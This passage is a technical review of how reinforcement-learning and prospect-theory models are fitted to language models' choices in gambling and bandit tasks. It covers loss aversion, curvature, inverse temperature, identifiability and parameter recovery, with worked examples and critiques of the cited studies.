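new V(unchosen) = (1 − d) × V(unchosen)

With d = 0.1, an option's value falls from 0.65 to 0.38 after five trials in which it isn't chosen. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) treats a model with forgetting as the most basic of its class. When rewards are positive, decay makes an option less attractive merely because the player hasn't chosen it recently, so decay also encourages repetition. When a language model receives every earlier outcome in each prompt, decay can only mean that older lines have less influence on the choice.

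### The Iowa Gambling Task

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay more, but their penalties exceed their gains overall, while C and D pay less but yield a net gain. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave an 80-round version to 120 people and five language models. The paper's choice counts imply 120 runs per language model.

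They fitted the prospect valence learning model, which first converts each outcome x into a subjective value u, as in prospect theory:

u = x^ρ for gains, and u = −λ × |x|^ρ for losses

It then updates every deck:

new V(deck) = A × V(deck) + u if the player chose that deck

new V(deck) = A × V(deck) if not

Li and colleagues call A the learning rate, but unlike α, it is the share of the old value that is kept each round, so a higher A means slower forgetting. The formula also contains no prediction error. An A of 0.9 and an α of 0.9 therefore describe almost opposite learners. The fourth parameter, c, sets the inverse temperature through β = 3^c − 1.

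The table gives the average estimates, along with the percentage of choices that went to each good deck in the last ten rounds.

| Participants | A | ρ | λ | c | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 32% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 27% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.41 | 40% | 57% |
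| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 80% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.52 | 58% | 39% |

Humans and the language models differ most clearly in A and ρ. At the human average for A, an outcome loses half its weight in two rounds, but this takes between four and five rounds for GPT-4o and 31 for DeepSeek-R1. At the human ρ, a penalty ten times as large counts about twice as much, compared with 6.6 to 9 times as much for the language models.

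The evidence on λ and c is weaker. Li and colleagues report that all five language models chose more consistently than people, but Gemini's average c was the same as the human average, and only the medians differed (0.41 against 0.35). Claude's λ was barely above the human average of 1.10 and counts as significantly higher because the human median was 0.59.

Li and colleagues concluded from these estimates that the language models relied more on accumulated outcomes than people did and generally reacted more strongly to them, especially to losses. They warn against using language models as substitutes for human participants, and the raw choices support that warning. In the last ten rounds, people took 62% of their cards from the two good decks and GPT-4o took 71%, while the other four language models took about 96% or 97%.

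However, the raw choices don't explain the difference. Every prompt listed all the earlier choices and outcomes, while people saw each result and a running total and had to remember the rest. A higher A may reflect that written record more than any difference in how people and language models learn, and people who could take notes might also have a higher A.

Li and colleagues also concluded that language models are more sensitive than people are to how often penalties occur, because each model favoured either deck C or deck D while people split their choices evenly between them. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred D, where penalties were rarer. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred C, so the five models did not all avoid frequent penalties. The 120 people could also have split evenly as a group even if each person favoured one deck.

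The fitted values of ρ also imply the opposite, that people should have been more sensitive than GPT-4o to the frequency of losses. A low ρ makes several small losses count more than one large loss of the same total. At the human estimate, four losses of 25 points count about 2.6 times as much as one loss of 100, compared with about 1.07 times at GPT-4o's estimate.

Standardised differences can make such contrasts look larger than they are. In a card-sorting task from the same study, the average reward sensitivity was 0.9974 for people and 0.9997 for GPT-4o. The gap is only 0.0023, but it comes to almost 19 standard deviations because the estimates hardly varied within either group. Runs of one language model often vary little. In the Iowa task, GPT-4o's A had a standard deviation of 0.0015, compared with 0.126 among people.

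### Reasoning models

Two of the five language models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They had the highest loss aversion and the lowest ρ of the five, and only they preferred deck C. This is weak evidence for an effect of reasoning, because the language models also differ in their makers and training, and because the prompt told all five to write down their reasons before choosing.

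A better test keeps the language model the same and changes how much it reasons. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) did this with o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left DeepSeek-R1 out of the parameter comparison because its thinking settings can't be changed. The paper also reports an exploitation rate, the share of choices that went to the machine with the best average payout so far. Calculating this rate requires no learning rate or inverse temperature, so it can show whether more reasoning changed the choices even when the fitted parameters are hard to interpret. In 2026, Wang and colleagues likewise reported how often language models switched planets after a loss, alongside their Rescorla–Wagner estimates.

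## Prospect-theory models and what their fits report

In a learning task, an option's value comes from the outcomes so far. A gambling question states the amounts and the chances, so there is nothing to learn, and the choice model only has to combine the stated numbers. Prospect theory does this with two functions. The value function is the one that Li and colleagues applied to card payouts:

v(x) = x^ρ for gains, and v(x) = −λ × |x|^ρ for losses

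The weighting function replaces a stated probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small chances count for more than stated and large ones for less. At γ = 0.685, for example, a 10% chance counts as 17% and a 90% chance as 77%. When γ is above 1, small chances count for less than stated.

If a mixed gamble has a gain with probability p and a loss with probability q, its value is:

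V(gamble) = w(p) × v(gain) + w(q) × v(loss)

If both outcomes are gains, the cumulative version of the theory treats the smaller gain as certain and applies the probability weight only to the additional value of the larger one. The softmax rule then gives the choice probability, as before.

### A mixed gamble by hand

Suppose the choice is between doing nothing and taking a gamble with a 50% chance of winning £10 and a 50% chance of losing £6. The gamble gains £2 on average. The calculation below uses the 1992 human estimates of ρ = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, with γ and β both set to 1.

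| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gain | 10^0.88 | 7.59 |
| Value of the loss | −2.25 × 6^0.88 | −10.89 |
| Value of the gamble | 0.5 × 7.59 − 0.5 × 10.89 | −1.65 |
| Probability of taking it | 1 / (1 + exp(1.65)) | 0.16 |

With λ = 1, the gamble would be worth +1.37 and the probability of taking it would be 0.80. Probability weighting matters much less here. If gains and losses share one γ, the weight w(0.5) multiplies both halves of the gamble, so it can shrink the total but can't change its sign.

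The two halves of the gamble cancel when the gain is λ^(1/ρ) times the loss. At the human values, where λ = 2.25, the gain must therefore be 2.5 times the loss, not 2.25 times. If ρ were 0.45, the same λ would require a gain six times the loss. Two estimates of λ are comparable only if they come with similar values of ρ.

### Lists, certainty equivalents and single gambles

A 2010 study of risk preferences in Vietnam by Tomomi Tanaka, Colin Camerer and Quang Nguyen used three lists of questions, each offering a choice between a safer and a riskier lottery. In the first list, the safer lottery pays $40 with a probability of 30% and $10 otherwise, while the riskier one has a 10% chance of a large prize and otherwise pays $5. The large prize rises from $68 to $1,700 over 14 questions, and the point where a chooser switches to the riskier lottery helps estimate ρ and γ.

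One list isn't enough to separate ρ from γ. In the first list, a chooser who follows the average payout switches to the riskier option at the seventh question. So does a chooser with ρ = 0.67 and γ = 0.685, because the extra weight on a 10% chance makes up for the reduced value of a large prize. In the second list, where the riskier option pays its prize 70% of the time, the average-payout chooser takes it from the start, while the other chooser waits until the eighth question. The third list has seven mixed questions, which are the only ones that help estimate λ.

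Rui Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave these 35 questions to seven language models. (A different group ran the two-planet bandit task.) They asked each question 256 times, in random order, and fitted the proportions of safe choices. The five open models had to answer with a label and no reasoning. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash could reason, but the instructions forbade them to calculate expected values. Wang and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive answers like those economists ask of people, and they accept that this ban may limit the models' performance.

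A second method uses the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the gamble. At ρ = 0.88 and γ = 1, a 50% chance of £12 has a certainty equivalent of £5.46, below its average payoff of £6. The researcher offers a range of sure amounts, notes where the answers change from rejecting the sure amount to accepting it, and finds the parameters whose predicted certainty equivalents are closest to those observed. This method doesn't need a softmax rule, so it doesn't estimate β.

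Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, were early to apply this method to language models. They showed each model a gamble and seven sure amounts, in 56 versions with 100 answers each. They counted a model as competent only if the amounts it accepted and rejected were consistent with a single switching point in more than 80% of its answers. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. Both weighted gains by their stated probabilities and were less averse to risk and loss than people. GPT-4 Turbo took risks to escape a sure loss, as people tend to, but GPT-4 did not.

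These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the prompt makes them hard to interpret even for those two models. The example that Ross and colleagues print includes the gamble's expected value, so a model could look perfectly rational by repeating that number as its certainty equivalent. Ross and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had memorised the original human studies.

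Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, reused the design with a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Their 56 questions involved amounts from 20 to 200, and they asked each one 100 times.

The third method offers one gamble at a time against a sure amount or nothing. Marks and Vollberg made a third of their 90 questions mixed gambles, with £0 as the alternative. They drew each loss from a fixed set of amounts and chose a gain between about half and three times the loss, a range that includes the human break-even ratio of 2.5. Every gamble was 50:50, so their formula has no γ. If a model distorted the 50%, the distortion would show up in the other parameters.

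### The estimates

The rows for language models that answered lottery lists come from Wang and colleagues, the Qwen row with certainty equivalents comes from Corazzini and colleagues, and the rows with single gambles come from Marks and Vollberg. Where a formula has separate parameters for gains and losses, the one for gains comes first. The last column, calculated from the other estimates, gives the gain that would exactly offset an equal chance of losing 5. This makes it easier to compare values of λ estimated with different values of ρ.

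| Chooser | Task | Formula | ρ | λ | γ | Gain that offsets a loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1992 | certainty equivalents | γ set to 1 for this comparison | 0.88 | 2.25 | – | 12.6 |
| People, 2010 | lottery lists | one ρ, one γ | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | lottery lists | one ρ, one γ, β fixed at 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | under 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | lottery lists | same | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
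| Qwen2.5-7B | lottery lists | same | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | lottery lists | same | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | lottery lists | same | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5-Mini | lottery lists | same | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 111 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | lottery lists | same | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, compressed | certainty equivalents | two ρ, two γ, no β | 1.06, 0.93 | 1.54 | 1.00, 0.80 | 6.0 |
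| claude-sonnet-4.5 | single gambles | two ρ, no γ, β fitted | 0.97, 0.91 | 1.19 | – | 5.5 |
| gemini-3-flash | single gambles | same | 0.34, 0.34 | 1.04 | – | 5.6 |
| grok-4.3 | single gambles | same | 0.92, 0.89 | 1.08 | – | 5.2 |
| llama-3.1-70b | single gambles | same | 0.22, 0.22 | 1.03 | – | 5.6 |
| llama-4-maverick | single gambles | same | 0.44, 0.31 | 1.59 | – | 8.7 |
| gpt-4o-mini | single gambles | same | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.88 | – | 2.5 |
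| gpt-5.2 | single gambles | same | 0.65, 0.63 | 1.08 | – | 5.3 |
| kimi-k2.5 | single gambles | same | 0.39, 0.38 | 1.05 | – | 5.5 |
| gpt-5-nano | single gambles | same | 0.51, 0.50 | 1.03 | – | 5.1 |

Seven of the nine models that Marks and Vollberg tested would risk losing £5 for a gain of between £5.10 and £5.60. The full range of λ, 0.88 to 1.59, overstates how much the models differ, because the two extremes come from models whose choices followed the amounts poorly. gpt-4o-mini took 54% of the gambles that were worse than the alternative on average. llama-4-maverick took only 32% of the ones that were better, and none of the money-based formulas fitted its choices well. Among the other seven models, λ ranges from 1.03 to 1.19.

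Even an estimate of λ slightly above 1 may not mean that a model weighs losses more than gains. When the gamble and the alternative had the same expected value, most of the models took the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time, whereas a formula based only on expected value predicts 50%. In a mixed gamble with equal gain and loss, a λ just above 1 is enough to reproduce this preference for declining, so the estimate may reflect only how a model breaks ties. The preference also partly explains why a version of prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models, although expected value could predict most of their choices.

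The lottery lists gave a λ of 0.01 for two models and 4.00 for a third. These are boundary estimates, values at the edge of the range the analysts searched. Taken literally, they mean that Llama-3.1-8B would risk $5 for a fraction of a cent, while GPT-5-Mini would require $111 to take the same risk. More likely, the seven mixed questions couldn't determine λ for these models, or prospect theory is the wrong description of their answers. Wang and colleagues likewise treat the two values of 0.01 as signs of irregular choices.

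Corazzini and colleagues take λ = 1.54 in their certainty-equivalent estimates for Qwen to mean that a gain must be about 1.5 times the loss to offset it. But their formula uses different curvatures for gains and losses, so the ratio changes with the stakes. With their estimates, a gain of about 20 offsets a loss of 20, but a gain of only about 152 offsets a loss of 200. The fitted model therefore weighs gains and losses about equally at the low end of the amounts they used and favours gains at the high end. When the curvatures differ, λ gives the relative weight of a loss and an equal gain only for amounts of one unit, so it would change if the same sums were written in cents.

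They also asked Qwen to play as a man and as a woman. Its λ fell to 0.80 in both roles, with a loss curvature of 0.60 and a loss weighting parameter of 0.70. I suspect the optimiser stopped at a limit or never left its starting values, because all three estimates are round and identical for both roles. I would therefore treat them as weak evidence about gender or loss aversion.

### Why the estimates disagree

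Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the language models. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B answered the same lists, and the same formula was fitted to their answers, but the 95% intervals for λ were 1.80 to 2.01 for the 14B model and 1.13 to 1.30 for the 32B model. Random variation in the answers can't explain a gap that large.

The method affects the estimates at least as much. Two studies fitted Qwen2.5-32B's curvature for gains, and one got 0.60 (clearly risk-averse) while the other got 1.06 (nearly risk-neutral). The studies differed in the questions, the amounts, the formula, the sampling temperature (0.7 and 1) and the model's numerical precision, so it is impossible to tell which difference was responsible.

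The choice rule is a plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues did not fit an inverse temperature, which in effect fixed β at 1. In the last question of the first list, the riskier option is worth $174.50 on average and the safer one $19, so a chooser with ρ = 1 and β = 1 would almost always take the riskier option. If a model takes it only 80% of the time because its answers are somewhat erratic, the formula, with β fixed and no probability weighting, can match that rate only by lowering ρ to about 0.47. If β were free, ρ could stay at 1 and β could fall to about 0.009.

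All seven of their estimates of ρ lie between 0.43 and 0.60. They interpret this as a consistent degree of risk aversion among the models with acceptable fits, but inconsistent answers could equally produce these values, since the formula has no separate term for inconsistency.

Curvature also affects choices differently in the single gambles. The estimates in the table come only from the mixed questions, where the alternative is always £0. If λ is 1 and both curvatures are equal, the gamble has a positive value whenever the gain is larger than the loss, whatever ρ is. So the gap between claude-sonnet-4.5 at 0.97 and gemini-3-flash at 0.34 doesn't imply the difference in risk aversion that it would for a gamble between two gains. The low value mainly means that the size of the stakes had less effect on how consistently the model chose.

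Smaller changes to the analysis affect λ less. For kimi-k2.5, Marks and Vollberg estimated λ at 1.046 using the mixed questions and two curvature parameters, and at 1.070 using all 90 questions and one curvature parameter. This difference of 0.024 is trivial for most purposes, but it is as large as the difference between λ and 1 for some of the other models.

Whether the model was allowed to calculate probably explains more of the difference in λ. gpt-5-nano was free to calculate and had a λ of 1.03, while GPT-5-Mini, from the same OpenAI family, was told not to compute expected values and had a λ of 4.00, the upper limit. The tasks and formulas also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But computing expected values is the most direct way to compare two gambles, so forbidding it is likely to change the answers, and the resulting λ describes the model under that restriction.

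### Risk aversion without a loss parameter

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoided prospect theory altogether. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. One of their examples offers 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Their value formula has a single parameter for risk aversion, written here as b to keep it apart from the inverse temperature:

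V = μ − b × (μ² + s²)

Here μ is the expected return and s the standard deviation. With returns written as decimals, the first portfolio is worth 0.05 − 0.0125b and the second 0.12 − 0.0544b. They tie at b = 1.67, and a more risk-averse chooser takes the first. The formula has no reference point, so it can't express loss aversion.

For open models, Buchanan and Foster estimated b from the logits of the tokens "A" and "B", without sampling any choices. They regressed the gap between the two logits on the differences in μ and in μ² + s². The estimate of b is minus the second slope divided by the first, and the constant in the regression captures any general preference for the option labelled A. Since the logits are computed before the sampling step, the sampling temperature doesn't affect the result. For closed models, they collected repeated answers and fitted a logit choice rule to them.

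They argue that researchers can observe a model's utilities directly as logits, because sampling a token with the softmax formula is mathematically the same as choosing the option with the highest utility after adding Gumbel noise, as in McFadden's model. The equivalence is exact, but it does not show that the language model values portfolios by return and risk. The formula for V remains a hypothesis about what affects the logits.

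All twelve models came out risk-averse, to degrees that varied between developers. They almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely ranked three portfolios in a circle. The strength of their preferences was less stable than these rankings. Moving an option to another position could change its logit, as could adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under Luce's choice rule, the added portfolio should not have changed the odds between the other two. Because of this instability, the sign of b is probably more trustworthy than its exact size.

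### Expected value and weak loss aversion

One recurring result in the gambling studies is that several newer models usually choose the option with the higher expected value. In the data from Marks and Vollberg, kimi-k2.5, grok-4.3, gemini-3-flash, gpt-5.2 and gpt-5-nano accepted at least 94% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the alternative and at most 10% of those with a lower one. For claude-sonnet-4.5, the rates were 84% and 11%.

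Second, loss aversion is usually weaker in the models than in people. GPT-4 in 2024, Qwen in 2025 and all nine models in 2026 had a λ below the human benchmark of 2.25. Gemini-2.5-Flash is a partial exception because, with a λ of 1.50 and a ρ of 0.50, it would need a gain of 11.3 to risk a loss of 5, not far from the 12.6 for people in 1992. Qwen2.5-14B would need 18.1, though prospect theory fitted its choices poorly.

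These results are closely related, because a chooser that follows expected value will have a λ close to 1 whatever it was trained on. A near-neutral λ in a capable model may therefore reflect its arithmetic more than its attitude to losses. The portfolio results are compatible with this, since Buchanan and Foster chose models that don't reason before answering and allowed them one token, and those models did not simply take the highest expected return. However, portfolio questions resemble financial advice, where caution is conventional, so the wording could explain the risk aversion equally well.

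Ross and colleagues came closest to testing the arithmetic explanation when they told GPT-4 to reason step by step. Its choices barely changed, but if those prompts stated the expected value, as their printed example does, GPT-4 had little left to calculate. A better test would give each model the same gambles twice, first allowing calculation and then forbidding it. It should include recent models, since both 2026 studies used models that were available in June of that year.

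## Which parameters the choices can pin down

A fitting program returns a value for λ even when the choices contain no information about it. In the lottery lists, the fits gave a λ of 0.01 for two language models and 4.00 for a third, but these values alone don't show how much they depend on the models' answers. A parameter can be hard to estimate for two reasons, which need different remedies.

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it predict different choices. The loss-aversion parameter λ isn't identifiable when every question is about gains. Identifying it requires questions with a possible loss, however many answers about gains there are.

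The second is that the parameter is identifiable but the data set is too small or too noisy. The three answers in the first worked example narrowed β only to between about 0.5 and 1, and more answers of the same kind would have narrowed it further.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) used simulated choices to study two parameters, δ and α (not a learning rate here). Choices without stated odds could not identify δ. Adding choices with stated odds made it identifiable in theory, but the practical gain was negligible. The other parameter, α, was identifiable from the start, and doubling the number of choices without stated odds cut its typical error by 27.1%. Error usually falls with the square root of the number of observations, so doubling them should cut it by about 29%. The improvement therefore came from the number of choices alone.

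### Learning rate against inverse temperature

Suppose machines F and J both start with a value of 0, and a player wins 1 on F. F's value is now α, and the softmax probability of choosing F next depends on β × α. This product is 1 for both a slow learner with consistent choices (α = 0.1, β = 10) and a fast learner with erratic ones (α = 0.5, β = 2), so both choose F next with probability 0.73.

Longer histories make it possible to tell them apart. The table gives the probability of choosing F after different outcomes on F, with J still untried. The last column gives the number of choices after that history that it would typically take to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the slow learner, if the player is one.

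| Outcomes on F | α = 0.1, β = 10 | α = 0.5, β = 2 | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| win | 0.73 | 0.73 | no number is enough |
| win, win | 0.87 | 0.82 | 300 |
| win, loss | 0.71 | 0.62 | 170 |
| ten wins | 0.999 | 0.88 | 25 |

So α and β are identifiable in this task, but a data set of mostly short histories would constrain them poorly. Very low learning rates are even harder to estimate. After two wins, α = 0.01 with β = 100 and α = 0.02 with β = 50 both predict F with probability of about 0.88, differing only in the third decimal place.

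Some versions of the model also multiply every reward by a sensitivity parameter. If values start at zero, doubling the sensitivity doubles every value, so halving β at the same time leaves every choice probability unchanged. The choices can therefore identify only the product of the two parameters, however long the task runs.

Because of this trade-off, a limit on β also affects α. If a player's true α is 0.1 and true β is 10, but the analyst caps β at 5, α has to rise to 0.2 to match the choice after one win. In the two-planet bandit task, most estimates of β were close to the limit of 5, so the estimates of α may be distorted too.

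### Repetition that looks like optimism

Suppose a language model learns from wins and losses at the same rate, α = 0.3, with β = 3 and a perseveration of κ = 1. Both machines start with a value of 0.5. The model plays F again with probability 0.81 after a win on F and 0.63 after a loss. It usually repeats F even after a loss because the tendency to repeat outweighs the fall in F's value.

If an analyst leaves out κ and fits separate learning rates for wins and losses, with β held at 3, the model needs an α⁺ of 0.97 to match the 0.81 probability of choosing F again after a win. No learning rate can raise F's value above J's after a loss, so the model can get no closer to 0.63 than 0.50, with α⁻ = 0. The fitted parameters describe an extreme optimist who ignores losses, although the player learned from wins and losses at the same rate.

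The two explanations predict different choices after a switch. Suppose the player wins on F, then tries J and loses. The repeating player chooses J again with probability 0.52, since J was its last choice. The optimist remembers the win on F and chooses J with probability 0.19. A data set with many switches can therefore distinguish the two explanations, but a language model that rarely switches provides few of these cases.

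Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, warn about this bias in studies of people. They propose a hybrid model with unequal learning rates and perseveration, and show in simulations that fitting it can identify which process produced the choices. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* fits three models to the same human choices: one with unequal learning rates, one with perseveration and one with both.

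The language-model studies need the same comparison. The rates of 0.87 and 0.10 that Schubert and colleagues estimated for Claude look much like those of the false optimist above. This similarity doesn't prove that Claude was merely repeating itself. Refitting the choices with κ would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

### Loss aversion, curvature and noise

In a question with only losses, λ multiplies the value of both options. For a 50% chance of losing £10 against a sure loss of £4, with no probability weighting, the softmax rule depends on:

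β × [V(gamble) − V(sure)] = −β × λ × (0.5 × 10^ρ − 4^ρ)

When a question involves only losses, the choices can pin down only the product βλ, not the choice sensitivity β or the loss aversion λ separately. At ρ = 0.88, for example, a player with λ = 2 and β = 1 takes one such gamble with probability 0.31, and so does a player with λ = 1 and β = 2. Marks and Vollberg therefore don't interpret λ when they fit it to loss-only questions.

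Gain-only questions determine β without λ, so adding them solves the problem only if β is the same for gains and losses. If a language model answers gain questions with a β of 2 and loss questions with a β of 1.6, perhaps because it handles negative numbers slightly less reliably, fitting a single β will give a λ of 0.8. That looks like a preference for gains, but it only reflects less consistent answers about losses. Marks and Vollberg point out that in their fits to all 90 questions, λ partly reflects this difference in consistency.

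Choices between a 50:50 mixed gamble and zero leave a different ambiguity. The player is indifferent when the gain is λ^(1/ρ) times the loss, so the indifference point fixes only that combination. Indifference requires a gain of 2.5 times the loss if ρ = 1 and λ = 2.5, but also if ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1.58. The two pairs differ in how quickly choices become more consistent as the stakes rise. For a gain of £12 and a loss of £4, the probability of accepting is 0.73 for both the first pair with β = 1 and the second with β = 6.6. If the stakes triple to £36 and £12, it rises to 0.95 for the first pair and 0.85 for the second.

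The estimate of ρ from such questions therefore depends on whether the softmax rule describes the noise correctly. If a language model's errors don't depend on the size of the stakes, the fit will lower ρ, and λ will move towards 1 with it.

For 50:50 gambles with only gains, curvature (ρ) trades off against the decision weight (w) of the 50% chance. The sure amount that matches the gamble is w^(1/ρ) times the prize, which is half the prize both when ρ = 1 and w = 0.50 and when ρ = 0.8 and w = 0.574. The one-parameter weighting function used for the lottery lists can't produce a weight above 0.5 at a 50% chance, but other combinations of its parameter γ with ρ also give half the prize, such as γ = 0.685 with ρ = 1.14.

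Gambles with other probabilities distinguish the two players. Offered a 10% chance of £12, a player with ρ and γ both equal to 1 would need at least £1.20 to give it up, while the player with γ = 0.685 and ρ = 1.14 would need at least £2.57.

### When β is fixed

Wang and colleagues in effect fixed β at 1 for the lottery lists, so curvature had to absorb any inconsistency in the answers. Fixing β also distorts the effect of curvature itself, as the original £5 question shows. These are the predictions for a 50% chance of £12 when β = 1:

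| ρ | V(gamble) − V(sure) | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.731 |
| 0.6 | −0.41 | 0.400 |
| 0.4 | −0.55 | 0.365 |
| 0.3 | −0.57 | 0.362 |
| 0.2 | −0.56 | 0.364 |

Lowering ρ first makes the gamble less likely, as risk aversion should. Below about 0.3 the probability rises again, because all the values approach 1 and the difference between them shrinks. A gambling rate of about 0.364 therefore fits two values of ρ almost equally well, one near 0.2 and one near 0.4, and repeating the question won't distinguish them. No positive ρ would fit a language model that took the gamble only 10% of the time, even though ordinary risk aversion could produce that rate.

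Fixing β also makes the estimate of ρ depend partly on the unit of money. At ρ = 0.4 and β = 1, the formula predicts that the gamble is chosen 37% of the time if the amounts are in pounds, but 3% of the time if the same amounts are in pence. A free β would adjust for the change of unit.

In an extreme case from Wang and colleagues, the choices did not pin down λ or γ. In a condition where phrases such as "uncertain" replaced some of the percentages, Qwen2.5-7B got a ρ of 0.010, the lowest value they allowed. At that curvature, $5 has a value of 1.016 and $1,700 a value of 1.077, so the formula predicts close to 50% for every question, and λ and γ have almost no effect. Changing λ from 0.01 to 4.00 alters the predicted choices in the mixed questions by less than one percentage point. The 95% intervals for λ and γ both ran from 0.010 to 4.000, the whole range allowed. Wang and colleagues were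 right to report these intervals, because the point estimate of λ alone (4.000) would have looked like strong loss aversion.

When an interval is narrow and lies against one limit of the allowed range, the likelihood does favour values near that limit. In the main condition, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's λ was 0.010, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.125. In such a case, it is more useful to ask whether the formula suits the choices at all.

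### Recovering known parameters

Algebra can find exact trade-offs, but it takes parameter recovery to show how precise the estimates will be with 90 questions or 300 rounds. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes parameter recovery in four steps: fit the model to real responses, simulate new responses from the fitted parameters, refit the model to the simulated responses, and compare the two sets of parameters. If they differ a lot, the estimates from the real data can't be trusted.

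Varying the amount of simulated data shows whether more data would improve parameter recovery. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, a study of how people judge their own accuracy, the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.97 for all six parameters with 25,000 trials per person. With 200 trials, it fell to 0.85 for one parameter and stayed above 0.98 for the rest. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* instead removed the noise from the simulated responses. Recovery improved for one set of parameters, so noise had been the main problem for that set. Another set still recovered only modestly, which suggests that the model had more parameters than the task could determine.

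Extra parameters usually make recovery worse. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, the average recovery correlation was 0.97 for a model with one parameter and 0.44 for a model with nine. The model with the best BIC had seven parameters and an average of 0.63. So the model that best describes the choices may have rather unreliable individual parameter estimates.

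There is no agreed threshold for good parameter recovery. *BioLLMAgent* (2026), which combines a language model with a reinforcement-learning model, reports correlations between true and recovered values above 0.84 for perseveration and above 0.61 for the learning parameters, and calls the second figure moderate but acceptable. A correlation of 0.61 means the true values explain only 37% of the variation in the recovered ones. That may be enough to detect a large difference between two groups, but not to rank individual language models. Correlations also miss systematic errors, and would still be perfect if every recovered value were half the true one.

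The simulated parameters should cover the values the real fits produced. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) does this by simulating from each participant's own estimates. It also checks that the parameters are only weakly correlated, since strong correlations would suggest that one parameter was capturing another's effect.

The main limit of parameter recovery is that it assumes the fitted model is true. In the repetition example, the player had equal learning rates and a habit of repeating its choices, but the fit made it look optimistic, with α⁺ = 0.97 and α⁻ = 0. Simulating choices from those fitted rates and refitting the same model would return about the same two rates, given enough trials, so the mistaken fit would easily pass the check.

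Confidence intervals can have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues calculated theirs by simulating choices from the fitted formula and refitting it, which is essentially a recovery test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the interval for ρ was only 0.578 to 0.592. This shows that the estimate would be stable if the formula were correct, but the formula was clearly wrong, since its predictions missed the observed choice rates by 33 percentage points on average.

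### Exploration in people and language models

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* checks its parameters more thoroughly than most language-model studies do. It used two bandit tasks that people had already done. In the first, two machines had fixed average payouts for ten rounds. In the second, the payouts of four machines drifted over 300 rounds, so the best machine could change.

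The choice model assumes that the player tracks both an estimated payout Q for each machine and its own uncertainty S about that payout. S falls when the player tries a machine and rises while it leaves the machine alone. The choice rule is:

P(machine) is proportional to exp(β × [Q + φ × S + κ × R])

R is 1 for the most recently chosen machine and 0 for the others. φ measures directed exploration, a preference for machines the player knows less about. A low β means random exploration. κ measures perseveration, in points of payout because it sits inside the brackets here.

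The study proves that the choice-rule parameters are identifiable, meaning that only one set of coefficients can produce the choice probabilities, if no list of differences between machines in Q, S or R across all rounds is a weighted sum of the other two lists. This condition almost always holds when payouts are random.

The proof has practical limits. It treats Q and S as known, because the researchers fixed the learning part of the model at the true properties of the task, so it does not cover the trade-off between a fitted learning rate and β. It identifies the coefficients β, β × φ and β × κ, so the analyst has to divide by β to get φ, and small errors become large when β is near zero. Two lists can also be nearly proportional without being exactly so. R and S are related, because the machine a player chose last is usually one it knows well. Among people in the four-machine task, the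 average φ was 0.88 with κ in the model and 0.16 without it.

For the recovery test, the researchers simulated 100 players for 300 rounds each in the four-machine task, using parameters typical of people. The average β was 0.168 and came back as 0.171, φ went from 0.879 to 0.872, and κ from 5.450 to 5.412. This is excellent recovery of the group averages for a large group of humanlike players. But each language-model condition had only 15 runs in this task, and the estimates were nowhere near the human ones:

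| Player, four-machine task | β | φ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.168 | 0.88 | 5.45 |
| o3-mini, less thinking | 0.073 | −6.56 | 12.08 |
| o3-mini, more thinking | 0.103 | −4.19 | −3.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 0.100 | −4.19 | 4.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, more thinking | 0.109 | −2.93 | −2.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.135 | −2.46 | −2.01 |
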